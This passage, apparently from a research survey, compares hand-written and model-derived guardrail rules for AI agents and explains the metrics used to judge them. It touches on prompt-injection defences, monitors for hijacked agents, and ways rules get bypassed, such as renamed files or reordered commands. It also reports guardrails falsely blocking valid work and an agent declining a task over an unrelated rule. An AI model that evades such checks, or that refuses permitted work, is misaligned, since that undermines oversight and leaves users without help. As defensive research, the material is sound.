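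Both researchers co-founded Failproof AI, which develops the software that runs the rules, so they have a financial interest in the outcome. They disclose this and have published the rules and the result of every attempt. They did not record how many hours they spent writing the rules, though this may take more effort than any other part of the method.

### SkillSentry: learning from successes as well

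A trace of a failed run shows what went wrong but not which similar actions are harmless. *SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses traces of successful runs too. The system supports agents that follow a skill, which is a document with instructions for one type of task. For example, an economics skill includes an instruction to convert all data to the same frequency before analysing it. Agents that did this successfully in some runs skipped it in others.

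A model lists the document's steps and the order they must follow, then compares this list with past runs. It identifies which commands count as carrying out a step, and extracts suggestions for doing the step well, from successful runs. It extracts warnings and failure patterns from failed runs. A failure pattern consists of commands associated with a failure and a reason to avoid them. If a pattern would discourage actions that agents took in successful runs, the model relaxes or removes the pattern.

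During a run, SkillSentry blocks an action that belongs to a later step if an earlier step is incomplete. It also blocks an action that matches a failure pattern, but allows it if the agent proposes the same action again. This limits the harm from a wrong pattern, but it also lets through a real mistake if the agent repeats it. When the agent tries to finish, SkillSentry checks for missing steps.

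Lu and colleagues tested SkillSentry on 15 skills with Claude Code and Codex, using two models for each. They averaged these results over the four combinations:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No SkillSentry | 62.6% |
| Without suggestions and warnings | 65.3% |
| Without failure patterns | 68.4% |
| All guidance in the prompt at the start | 73.5% |
| Full SkillSentry | 77.7% |

Removing the suggestions and warnings hurt performance more than removing the failure patterns, so the advice was at least as important as the one-time blocks. Most of the gain remained even when the agent received all the guidance at the start instead of at the relevant step.

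The researchers kept only skills that every combination had completed at least once in five tries, because SkillSentry aims to make existing abilities more reliable. For each skill, they learned rules from five versions of a task and tested them on three others, so the test measures how well the rules transfer to close variants. SkillSentry also needs a way to identify which past runs succeeded. The benchmark had an automatic grader for every task, but many real tasks don't have one.

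### TellOnce: from a correction to a check

Users often tell an agent what it did wrong, and *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns these corrections into rules. A correction identifies the mistake, but the system still has to work out how broadly the correction applies. "Be detailed this time" should affect one answer, while "from now on, be more detailed" should change the stored rule.

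Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." TellOnce handles the correction as follows:

1. A model decides whether the message contains a lasting requirement, and extracts the behaviour, its scope and any exceptions. It must support the rule with the user's own words.
2. It compares the rule with those already in the library, and reuses, revises or replaces an existing rule where it can.
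3. It proposes a check. Code can test simple requirements, such as a word limit. The rule about comments needs a model, which compares the file before and after the edit.
4. It writes three to nine test cases, including some that break the rule, some that follow it, and at least one to which it doesn't apply.
5. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers. The check becomes active only if these labels match and the check itself gives the right result on every case.

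In the paper's example, a comment explains that the program retries a request because an old proxy server closes idle connections. The check fails if the agent keeps the retry but deletes the explanation, and passes if the agent rewords the explanation. If the harness has no record of the original comment, the check returns "unknown" and does not block the edit.

If no check passes the tests after three rounds of revision, TellOnce keeps a clear rule as advice and leaves an ambiguous one inactive. In a separate test with 31 rules, it correctly wrote no checks for the 19 rules it could not verify. Eight of the other 12 got a check that passed all its test cases.

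For the main experiment, three simulated users with different preferences corrected the agents during a set of practice tasks. The researchers then froze the rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. ClawArena tests agents in workspaces whose contents change, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning group trips. The table gives the share of questions on which an agent violated at least one preference:

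| Benchmark and model | No memory | Relevant rules as text | Rules with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

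Telling the agent the rules accounted for most of the improvement in five of the six rows. Checks added about 15 points on ClawArena and much less on MemoryArena, where the rule text alone had already prevented most violations. Task scores hardly changed.

One model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, wrote the rules, ran the model-based checks and judged the final results. If it misunderstood a preference in the same way each time, the experiment would not reveal the mistake. The tested version could also reject an action before it ran, whereas the plugin that Zhou and colleagues released for Claude Code checks the agent's work only when the agent tries to stop.

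TellOnce must first select the rules that matter for a task, which gets harder as the library grows. It found 93% of the relevant rules in a library of 47 but only 80% in a library of 497, where 30% of the rules it selected were irrelevant.

Corrections also come too late to prevent the first mistake. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) raises this objection to TRACE, a similar system that turns users' corrections into rules for coding agents. TRACE enforces its rules by matching patterns in the agent's commands, which works for a banned command but can't show what a program returns when a requested entry is missing. The harness has to run the program on such a case to check that, and someone has to decide the correct result before a user complains.

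## How derived rule sets differ from hand-written ones

Developers can base rules on a written policy or on failed runs, and can write the rules themselves or have a model write them. Few studies compare these choices on the same tasks. Most of those that do give the model and the person different source material, so a difference in results may come from the material, from who wrote the rules, or from both.

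### Coverage

A rule set's coverage is the share of invalid actions it can catch. There are some direct comparisons of coverage between hand-written and derived rule sets, and in two of them the person and the model worked from the same policy.

In the τ²-Bench test by Yu and colleagues, a small model's rules did about as well as 16 hand-written ones. With no rules enforced, 66.3% of the agent's data-changing calls in the airline tasks broke a clause that the hand-written rules covered. The model's rules cut this to 2.6%, and in the retail tasks they cut it from 30.8% to 6.9%. Because the hand-written rules defined what counted as a violation, the test couldn't show whether the model's rules also caught things the person had left out.

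*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reuses the 88 medical requirements from the study by Hong and colleagues, who had coded checks for 23 of them by hand. An automatic pipeline produced rules for more of them in Cedar, a language for access policies. An attempted misuse got past the tool server's own checks in 49 runs, and the Cedar rules blocked it in 42 of them. But the block rate counts violations of the pipeline's own rules, so it doesn't show that the additional rules were correct. Where a requirement called for medical knowledge, the generated rule may be a guess.

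Wang and colleagues, who developed AgentSpec, had OpenAI's o1 write rules for the same three kinds of agent they had tested with existing rules. For the coding agent and the household robot, o1 received a description of the agent and its tools, three sample rules, and a tenth of the risky scenarios. The researchers tested its rules on the rest. For the self-driving car, o1 worked only from the traffic laws.

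| Agent | Existing rules | Rules by o1 | Precision of o1's rules | Recall of o1's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Over 90% of risky programs stopped | 87.3% stopped | Not reported | Not reported |
| Household robot | All hazardous tasks stopped | 95.6% stopped | 95.6% | 71.0% |
| Self-driving car | Violations prevented in 8 of 8 scenarios | 5 of 8 | Not reported | Not reported |

The existing rules did better in every row, but two of the results need qualification. By the per-category counts, the hand-written rules for the coding agent flagged 333 of 422 programs, or 79%. The figure of over 90% matches these counts only after excluding two categories in which the agent ran code without the fault the agent had been told to include. The existing rules for the car came from FixDrive, a system that automatically repairs driving behaviour, so a person may not have written them.

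The precision and recall reported for the robot are also hard to interpret. Precision normally means the share of blocks that are correct, and recall means the share of risky cases that the rules stop. The paper gives 95.6% as both the precision and the share of risky cases stopped. If the two labels are swapped, precision was 71%, and about three in ten blocks stopped a safe task.

### How broad each rule is

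The rules that o1 wrote were sometimes too narrow. When the examples of sensitive files named particular files in a system folder, a rule matched those files but missed similar ones. Other rules were too broad. o1 turned the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. The hand-written rule checks what the robot is pouring onto. o1's collision rule for the car made it stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, while the existing rule adjusted the following and overtaking distances.

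*AIR* (2026), a system for responding to incidents caused by agents, reports that GPT-5 also wrote rules that were too narrow or too broad. A condition about putting a metal fork in a microwave would miss other dangerous objects, while "microwave may cause a fire hazard" would flag harmless uses. Both sets of examples come from direct tests of generated rules, but the vague guidelines also contributed to the errors. A person given only the sentence about pouring might also have written a bad rule, or might have asked what it meant.

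A study of email security measured breadth more closely, though it concerns a different kind of rule. Its rules search incoming mail for signs of an attack and send suspicious messages on for further checks. They don't decide whether an agent's action may run. Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, tested ADÉ, a model-based system that writes such rules at their company, Sublime Security. They removed one hand-written rule at a time from ADÉ's reference library and gave ADÉ a single malicious email that the missing rule would have caught. ADÉ could test its drafts on past mail and revise them. The researchers then ran both versions on about 45,000 emails. Added up over 11 pairs of rules, the results were:

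| | Hand-written rules | ADÉ's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 3,411 | 756 |
| Malicious emails among them | 3,345 | 740 |
| Harmless emails among them | 66 (1.9%) | 16 (2.1%) |
| Average brittleness, from 0 to 100 | 68.8 | 69.1 |

Ten of ADÉ's 11 rules matched fewer emails than their human-written counterparts. The largest gap was for fraud emails whose reply address differs from the sender's, where the human-written rule matched 1,557 and ADÉ's matched 35. All 16 of ADÉ's false alarms came from its rule for messages impersonating the company Coinbase, the only one broader than its human-written counterpart. Overall, ADÉ's matches were about as likely to be wrong as those of the human-written rules.

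The brittleness score rises when a rule relies on exact matches, such as a particular domain name, which an attacker can easily change. It falls when the rule relies on behaviour, such as whether the sender has written before. The two sets scored almost the same. However, the score is based on the text of the rules, and nobody tried to evade them.

Bertiger and colleagues call the comparison somewhat "apples to oranges", because ADÉ worked from one email and the human authors worked from a large collection. ADÉ's rule may be narrower only because of that difference. A person who had seen only one fraudulent email might also have written a rule that caught 35.

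### False blocks

Both hand-written and failure-derived rules can stop agents from doing legitimate work. Only 5% of the blocks by one hand-written airline gate were correct. AgentGuard's derived guardrails were only advice, but they led an agent to give up legitimate work in 19% of runs. These rates come from separate studies with different agents and tasks, so they can't show which kind of rule is worse.

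Developers can check a rule of either kind for false blocks by replaying it over recorded runs before they deploy it. Yu and colleagues use runs from an agent that had no gate, and flag any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to some tool in successful runs. One rule in their development tasks would have refused 95.9% of such calls. The replay requires no new runs and no model, but it can't reveal a false block on an action that the agent never took.

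There is one direct comparison between expert rules and the same rules after revision. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, start with rules that experts wrote in AgentSpec and with traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The revision works as follows:

1. A program runs the rules on the traces and collects the unsafe traces they miss and the safe ones they block.
2. A logic solver looks for facts that are common in one group and rare in the other.
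3. The program uses those facts to propose edits, such as an added condition or an exception.
4. It keeps the edit that scores best on all the traces, and repeats the process until no edit helps.

Revising a rule that blocks destructive file commands might, for example, add an exception for temporary files. On 291 traces from coding agents and household robots, the revised rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.93 out of 1 and reduced false alarms by up to 94%.

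Since the program keeps the edits that best fit the labelled traces, a high score on those traces partly reflects that selection. Ma and colleagues also report that the rules work on unseen tasks. The program can only combine facts that someone has already written code to detect, and each domain has 16 to 24 such facts. If none of them identifies a temporary file, the program can't add an exception for temporary files.

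### Rules that fit only the failures seen

Rules that a program derives from failures can rely on accidental details of those failures, such as a file's name. Such rules score well on the runs that produced them but fail when the name changes. Hand-written rules can have the same fault, but an author who works from a policy is not fitting the rules to particular runs.

*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that screens out such rules before testing them. A model called the Designer writes a harness, which consists of a policy text and a program that can allow, rewrite or block tool calls. It revises the harness after reading how an agent handled ordinary tasks and attacks. The attacks include harmful requests from the user and instructions hidden in a file or message.

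Before each test, a second model, the Criticizer, receives the new rules and a description of the domain. It doesn't receive the test tasks, the earlier results or the Designer's reasoning. It checks whether each rule could easily be bypassed, such as by renaming or moving a file, rewording an instruction or using an equivalent tool. If a rule depends on a detail that the domain description doesn't justify, the Criticizer returns the rule to the Designer.

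Li and colleagues measured the Criticizer's effect by running the search with and without it in three domains, each time to protect an agent based on the model Kimi-K2.5. The score is the percentage of ordinary tasks completed minus the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Domain | Search tasks, with Criticizer | Search tasks, without | New tasks, with Criticizer | New tasks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
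| Finance | 65 | 65 | 69.0 | 50.5 |
| Telecom | 85 | 95 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| File system | 35 | 45 | 81.4 | 50.5 |

Without the Criticizer, the harnesses scored the same or better on the tasks used for the search but worse on new ones. In telecom, the cause was visible in the code. One rule protected personal data only if the agent used a tool called `query_customer` or `query_account`, so it would not have applied to the same tool under another name. In finance, neither harness contained rules of this kind, so the 18.6-point gap must have another cause. Each figure comes from a single search, so the differences could be due to chance.

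The file-system search shows why selecting rules by test scores alone doesn't remove brittle ones. Even without the Criticizer, the Designer identified one of its rules as dependent on file names and wrote two versions that weren't. The selection procedure still chose the brittle version because it scored just as well on the search tasks and used fewer tokens.

### Against expert-built defences

Li and colleagues also compared their harnesses with three expert-designed systems. CaMeL restricts what untrusted data can influence, DRIFT checks each call against a plan, and Progent limits the agent to the permissions that a request needs. The table shows results averaged over five models in three domains.

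| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful user requests that succeeded | Hidden instructions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 50.9% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 69.7% | 44.3% | 31.1% |
| DRIFT | 77.1% | 49.3% | 35.2% |
| Progent | 56.4% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8% | 12.6% | 7.4% |

EvoSafeHarness stopped about as many attacks as Progent and let the agent complete far more ordinary work. This compares the defences directly, but it is a poor test of whether a search or an expert writes better rules. The search produced a separate harness for each of the 15 combinations of model and domain, with 60 practice tasks per domain, while the researchers adapted each expert design once and then left it unchanged. An expert with the same practice tasks might also have adjusted CaMeL. Progent's rules aren't hand-written either, because a model writes the permissions for each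 request.

The search itself drew on expert work, starting from principles that the researchers had distilled from CaMeL and DRIFT. In tests with Kimi-K2.5, leaving out these principles lowered the score on new tasks by 9.5 to 11.9 points.

Some rules became broader as the search went on. Early versions blocked individual ways of leaking a file, such as an upload command or a copy into a hidden folder. Later versions replaced these with a single rule that data from a sensitive file may not leave the locations named in the task. The broader rule also stopped routes the agent hadn't yet tried.

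Broader rules can block valid actions that don't appear in the tests. One finance harness lets the agent sell an asset or pay an outside account, but once the agent has done one, the harness blocks the other, because together they could drain the user's account. None of the test tasks had a user who wanted to sell shares to make a payment, so the tests didn't measure how often the rule would block such a user.

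### Simpler uses of the same compute

A search for better rules runs the agent many times. The agent might gain just as much from using those runs as extra attempts at the task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models. They gave each method a budget of five rounds or attempts. In one condition the methods could use the benchmark's tests as feedback, and in the other they couldn't. The average success rates were:

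| Method | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts, with one selected | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of the harness | 67.4% | 69.7% |

Revising the harness did little to improve the success rate of a single attempt. Most of its apparent benefit came from the extra attempts. When the researchers counted a task as solved if any of the five rounds solved it, the success rate with revision reached 79.0%, still below 82.0%.

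They then divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for revising the harness, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. On the final tasks, the average was 63.2% both before and after revision. One model gained 1.2 points, one lost 1.4 and one stayed the same.

This applies to rule layers only by inference, because the revisions could change prompts, tools and memory as well as checks. Repeated attempts are also a realistic alternative only where they do no harm. An agent can try a coding task five times in a sandbox and keep the best result, but it can't do that with real payments.

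Revising the harness did help in long games with unfamiliar rules. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 with harness revision and 43.3 with repeated refinement of its play on the same budget. The agent revised its harness separately for each game, so the result doesn't show that the revisions would carry over to other games.

### How Self-Harness accepts an edit

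Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, report much better results on new tasks. In their system, a model revises the harness it runs in. A program groups failed runs that share the same final error and the same underlying behaviour, and the model proposes several small edits that each address one group. The system tests every edit on two sets of tasks. The model sees traces from the first set only. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes in the number of passes on the two sets. The system accepts an edit if

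Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and max(Δ₁, Δ₂) > 0.

The system rejects an edit that gains three passes on the first set but loses one on the second, even though the total rises. It merges accepted edits into the next version and records the rejected ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks, and the final harness did better on both sets in all nine combinations. On the second set, the smallest gain was from 48.5% to 50.0%, or one more success in 66 attempts. The largest was from 41.1% to 77.8%, for GLM-5 on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps.

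The second set isn't an unbiased test, though, because the system uses it to decide which edits to keep. With two attempts per task, an edit can pass by luck, and choosing among many edits favours the lucky ones. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues reserved a third set that played no part in the choice, the average gain disappeared. Their models and methods differed from those in Self-Harness, and luck is unlikely to explain a gain as large as GLM-5's, but the smallest gains in Self-Harness could easily be due to selection.

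The acceptance rule also measures only task completion, so an edit that blocks some valid actions would pass as long as the agent finds another way to finish. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-stakes changes would need a stricter test.

### Ageing and upkeep

Every rule set needs upkeep as tools and policies change. A rule that cites a policy clause should come up for review when the clause changes. A rule derived from a failure has no similar trigger for review, even though a new model may no longer make the mistake that the rule was meant to stop. No available study directly compares the upkeep of the two kinds of rule set, but one case study followed a collection of fixes over time.

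*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) studies a personal collection of documents and scripts that three agent tools edited daily. The records show 118 failures over about six weeks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi responded to 23 of them with a written rule and 38 with code, such as a hook or an automatic check. The other 57 led only to a correction of the affected file. The next table shows whether the same kind of failure happened again.

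| Kind of failure | Failures | Recurred | Did not recur | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Fault in the agent tool or its provider | 14 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All others | 30 | 11 | 5 | 14 |
| **Total** | **118** | **39** | **8** | **71** |

Many outcomes are unknown because the study ended less than a week after the fix. Audits on a single day found 35 of the failures involving outdated documentation. Still, this kind of failure kept returning in new forms because each check stopped only the pattern it described. Wrong counts of scripts appeared after a check was added for files that must change together, and references to renamed scripts appeared after a check was added for wrong counts.

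The fixes also caused problems. A hook against destructive commands blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions and all four attempted force-pushes, but it also blocked a harmless edit that quoted one of those commands, and did so again weeks later. It missed a version of a forbidden command in which another option came first. A background program, added to keep copies of the files up to date, set aside unsaved edits 197 times, sometimes causing conflicts while agents were working.

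The written rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A manual clean-up cut them to 11,877 words, but they had grown back to 15,122 by the end of the study.

To find out whether old fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures with and without their fixes, three times each, using Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agent declined one task because of an unrelated rule about deadlines. In the other four:

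- Without an automatic check, the agent left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs. With the check, it corrected them in both runs it completed.
- It never quoted a decision that a later entry had reversed, even without the written rule against doing so.
- It never used a long dash in a cover letter, with or without the check. A written ban on dashes was present in both conditions.
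- It never tried the destructive command that the hook was meant to stop.

Only the second of these results suggests that a fix has become unnecessary, and three runs are weak evidence for that. In the fourth, the agent never reached the situation where the hook would matter. Removing the hook on that basis would be a mistake, since an unused hook does little harm and a single destructive command may wipe out unsaved work.

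Developers can replay failures after every model upgrade, since the 30 main runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in model use. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to retest the rule. Some developers have retired rules, as Agarwal and Jain did with FIRE's broadest ones.

### Explaining a verdict

Hand-written and derived rules differ in how a blocked action can be explained, though this comparison is again an inference across studies. For a hand-written rule, an operator can cite the policy clause behind it. For derived rules, *AgentGuard* links each rule to the failed runs that support it, and Self-Harness records which failure an edit addresses and how the edit scored. These records explain how a rule came about, but they don't give anyone the authority to refuse a request. For example, it helps an engineer to know that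 an earlier agent cancelled the wrong flight in a similar case, but that is a poor reason to give a customer.

Rules written by a model can be as readable as rules written by a person. Bertiger and colleagues found that ADÉ added more helpful comments than most human authors. Practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules as much easier to interpret than a neural classifier, but the comparison did not include the expert rules AutoSpec started from. How well a rule is explained depends mainly on whether its author recorded a reason. A model working from a policy can cite the relevant clause, just as a person can.

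### A model proposes, a person or a test admits

Many teams combine the methods. A model proposes rules from failures, and a person or a test suite decides which to use. The evidence supports using both kinds of review, because they catch different errors.

Tests are good for finding rules that don't work, as the trial conversations run by Shi and colleagues showed. But they can't reveal that a rule depends on a particular file name if every test uses that name, or that a rule wrongly blocks an action if no test includes that action.

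A reviewer can notice both problems by reading the rule and asking what else it would match. *AIR* calls for human correction of generated rules partly for this reason and partly because some rules proposed impossible remedies, such as restoring a file that no longer existed. At Sublime Security, a reviewer has to approve each of ADÉ's rules. But people also miss errors. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi required personal approval for every change to a rule or check, and the hook that blocked quoted commands and missed reordered ones still got through, although a few test commands would have exposed both faults.

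No study here compares a mixed process with a purely manual one given the same failures and hours of work. AutoSpec and EvoSafeHarness come closest, since both start from expert designs and improve them with data. Their results support starting with the expert's rules and using failures to correct them. An airline would first code its cancellation policy, then let a model propose changes whenever the rules blocked a valid action or allowed an invalid one. A person would approve each change only after it passed tests on a stored set of valid and invalid bookings, including some that no agent has yet attempted.

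## Measuring catches, misses and false blocks

An airline that tests a rule change on stored bookings gets four counts: invalid actions blocked, invalid actions allowed, valid actions blocked and valid actions allowed. Published tests usually reduce these to one or two percentages, some of which make weak rules look strong.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, with these results:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
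|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid actions | 30 (catches) | 20 (misses) | 50 |
| Valid actions | 19 (false blocks) | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

Five rates follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of all actions that are invalid, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of invalid actions that the rules block, 30 of 50, or 60%.
- The false-block rate is the share of valid actions that the rules block, 19 of 950, or 2%.
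- Precision is the share of blocks that are correct, 30 of 49, or 61%.
- Lift is precision divided by the base rate, 61% over 5%, or about 12. Blocking actions at random would give a lift of 1.

If the false-block rate were 0.5%, the rules would block about five valid actions instead of 19. Precision would rise to 86%, and lift would rise to 17.

The difference between a false-block rate of 0.5% and one of 2% matters more in longer runs. If the rate is *f*, the probability of at least one false block in a run of *n* valid actions is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For 30 actions, that is 14% at the lower rate and 45% at the higher one. The formula assumes that false blocks are independent. In practice, a faulty rule tends to block the same kind of action every time, so false blocks are concentrated in some runs.

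Precision also depends on how often the agent goes wrong. For recall *r* and base rate π,

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how detectors would perform when attacks are rare. In the example, if a better model proposes only 10 invalid actions in 1,000, then with the same rules, the same recall and a false-block rate of 2%, precision falls from 61% to 23%.

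Many tests use tasks on which agents fail often, which inflates precision, the share of flags that are correct. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a monitor that flags failed runs by customer-service agents. In its data, 87% of runs had failed, and 98% of the flags were correct. The monitor caught 63% of failures and flagged 10% of successes. With the same two rates, 25% of flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed.

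High recall can be just as misleading when a guard also flags many harmless cases. *StepShield* (2026) tests how soon monitors detect misbehaving agents. One pattern-matching guard in the test had a recall of 86% but flagged 78% of the harmless cases. At the test's base rate of 8.1%, the guard's precision was 8.9%, so a case it flagged was only 1.1 times as likely to be misbehavior as a case picked at random. A model acting as judge had a recall of 95.4% and flagged 5.6% of harmless cases, for a precision of about 60%.

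### Calls, tasks and runs

A false-block rate is hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it counts calls or tasks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that compares tool calls with what the user asked for. It flagged 26.5% of harmless calls and sent them to a second check. Before that check, 40.8% of harmless tasks had a flag and the system blocked 32.9% of them. Someone who reads only the rate per call would underestimate how many users the system obstructs.

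A block during a harmless task can be correct, because the agent may propose an invalid call while helping an honest customer. To count false blocks, a test has to record whether the policy allowed each blocked call.

The number of blocks doesn't measure how much harm the rules prevented either. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule layer on τ²-Bench with five small and mid-sized models. The layer stopped 1,702 calls over two sets of runs. In the comparable set without the layer, at least 33 forbidden calls ran and changed data. Many of the stopped calls would have done nothing, because the agent had called a tool that belonged to the customer's device or was repeating a call the rules had already denied.

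### GuardianAgentBench

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured their guardrails by scenario in *Guardian Agent Bench*. Their benchmark has 580 scenarios and 81 tools in six areas: customer service, email, calendars, finance, business data and internal company knowledge. Each scenario has a user's request, simulated replies from the tools, and the correct sequence of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, and at least two people had to approve each one. In 182 scenarios, the researchers altered a tool's reply, for example by removing data or planting an instruction.

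An agent passes if it makes the right calls and gives an accurate answer. Sonnet 4.5 also judged this, and it agreed with people on 56 of 60 sampled cases. Even the best combination of model and agent software averaged only 74.8%. The researchers sorted the failures into five types:

| Failure type | Example | Share of a model's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing call | Creating an event without checking for conflicts | 36–57% |
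| Repeated call | Making the same unsuitable call again | 20–32% |
| Wrong tool | Looking up free slots when the task needs a conflict check | 13–25% |
| Wrong or missing argument | Giving a date in the wrong format | 5–17% |
| Wrong order | Cancelling an order before checking that it is eligible | 1–4% |

Three guardrails examine each call before it runs. One checks the call's arguments, another checks whether the agent has skipped a required tool, and the third checks whether the call is redundant or irrelevant. If any check fails, the agent receives feedback and revises its plan. After two unsuccessful retries, the harness blocks the call and alerts a person. Sonnet 4.5 makes each decision, so the guardrails are model judges rather than coded rules, although Naik and colleagues describe them as rule-based.

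The detailed results are for Claude Opus 4.5 running in LlamaIndex, a common framework for building agents:

| Result without guardrails | Scenarios | Changed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 151 | 30 then passed (19.9%) |
| Passed | 429 | 2 then failed (0.5%) |

Both percentages are measured per scenario. The 19.9% is a recovery rate, which can be lower than recall because a guardrail may catch a mistake that the agent then fails to correct. The 0.5% includes only scenarios that failed because of a false block. If a guardrail stopped a valid call but the agent succeeded in making it on the next try, the scenario still passed, so the false-block rate per call could be higher than 0.5%. The scenarios are also short, averaging about two successive rounds of calls, so a longer task would give the guardrails more chances to make errors.

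Chance is unlikely to explain the recoveries. If the guardrails had no effect, rerunning the agent should turn about as many passes into failures as failures into passes, but 2 passes became failures and 30 failures became passes. The false-positive rate is less certain, since two errors in 429 scenarios give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 1.7%.

The false-positive rate may also have been low because the researchers removed every scenario with more than one equally good sequence of calls, since these were hard to grade. A strict guardrail is most likely to flag a valid alternative as an error in such scenarios. The same model also wrote the scenarios, ran the guardrails and judged the results, so the guardrails and the answer key may rest on assumptions that real users would not share.

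Naik and colleagues also tried adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt. This raised the overall scores of the two best models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro, by less than half a point and lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's by 0.3 points. The guardrails raised every model's score, by 2.8 to 7.7 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most from the guardrails, but the prompt alone raised its score by 5.5 points. The guardrails also use a second model and allow retries, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their advantage comes from blocking calls.

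### Failures with no call to check

Missing calls made up 52–57% of failures for Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, and 46–48% for Claude Opus 4.5. Naik and colleagues conclude that stronger models mostly fail by leaving out calls, while weaker ones make wrong or repeated calls. These results fit that conclusion only loosely, because Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score and GPT-OSS-120B had one of the lowest. The percentages are shares of failures, so a model that gets better at choosing the right tools will show a larger share of missing calls even if it omits no more than before.

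If 55% of an agent's failures are missing calls, a rule layer that only checks whether each proposed call is acceptable in itself can prevent at most about 45% of the failures. Rules that require earlier steps, or a check when the agent tries to finish, can raise this limit by catching missing calls. GuardianAgentBench doesn't report how many missing calls each could detect.

Naagarajan and Streif found an even larger share of omissions. They replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and looked for a change to the database that had made the task impossible. Only 66 runs (11%) contained one. In the others, the agent had stopped or handed the customer to a person while the task was still possible. Nearly 40% of the failed airline runs contained a harmful change, compared with about 2% of the failed shop runs, so equally good rules could prevent many of the airline's failures but almost none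 of the shop's.

A test should report recall separately for wrong actions and for omissions. If it counts only wrong actions, the rules can have perfect recall while most tasks still fail.

### A good score with almost no lift

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to detect failing runs early. A program turns recorded traces into a small state machine, in which each state stands for the agent's latest kind of action, such as searching or editing. The monitor follows a new run through this machine and flags the run if its path is too repetitive or visits too few different states. The program sets these limits from training runs.

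The test covered two coding datasets, SWE-agent and SWE-smith, and two parts of τ²-Bench:

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 85.9% | 95.5% | 1.02 |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 76.0% | 79.2% | 1.27 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 31.0% | 60.0% | 0.95 |
| SWE-smith | 16.0% | 100% | 1.00 |

On the SWE-agent runs, the monitor has an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.904. As Cho and colleagues point out, a trivial method that flags every run would score slightly higher, at 0.914. This is because 84.3% of those runs failed, so flagging all of them gives a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 100%.

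The published figures imply that the monitor flagged about 94% of all SWE-agent runs and had a false-alarm rate of about 84%, meaning it flagged that share of the successful runs. It raised its flag after 32% of a run on average, and the paper counts the remaining 68% as computation saved. Stopping every flagged run would save that computation but lose most of the agent's successes.

The state machine's features have some value for predicting failure. A quarter of the way through a SWE-agent run, risk scores based on them were higher for a failing run than for a successful one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a stricter limit on repetition, every flag was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures. If a flag ends the run, a developer might accept the missed failures to avoid stopping successful runs.

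The maximum possible lift depends on the base rate, because precision cannot exceed 100%. At a base rate of 84.3%, even a perfect monitor has a lift of only 1.19, while at a base rate of 5% the maximum is 20. Lift shows whether a monitor beats blind guessing on one dataset, but it is a poor way to compare monitors across datasets. Recall and the false-block rate are better for that.

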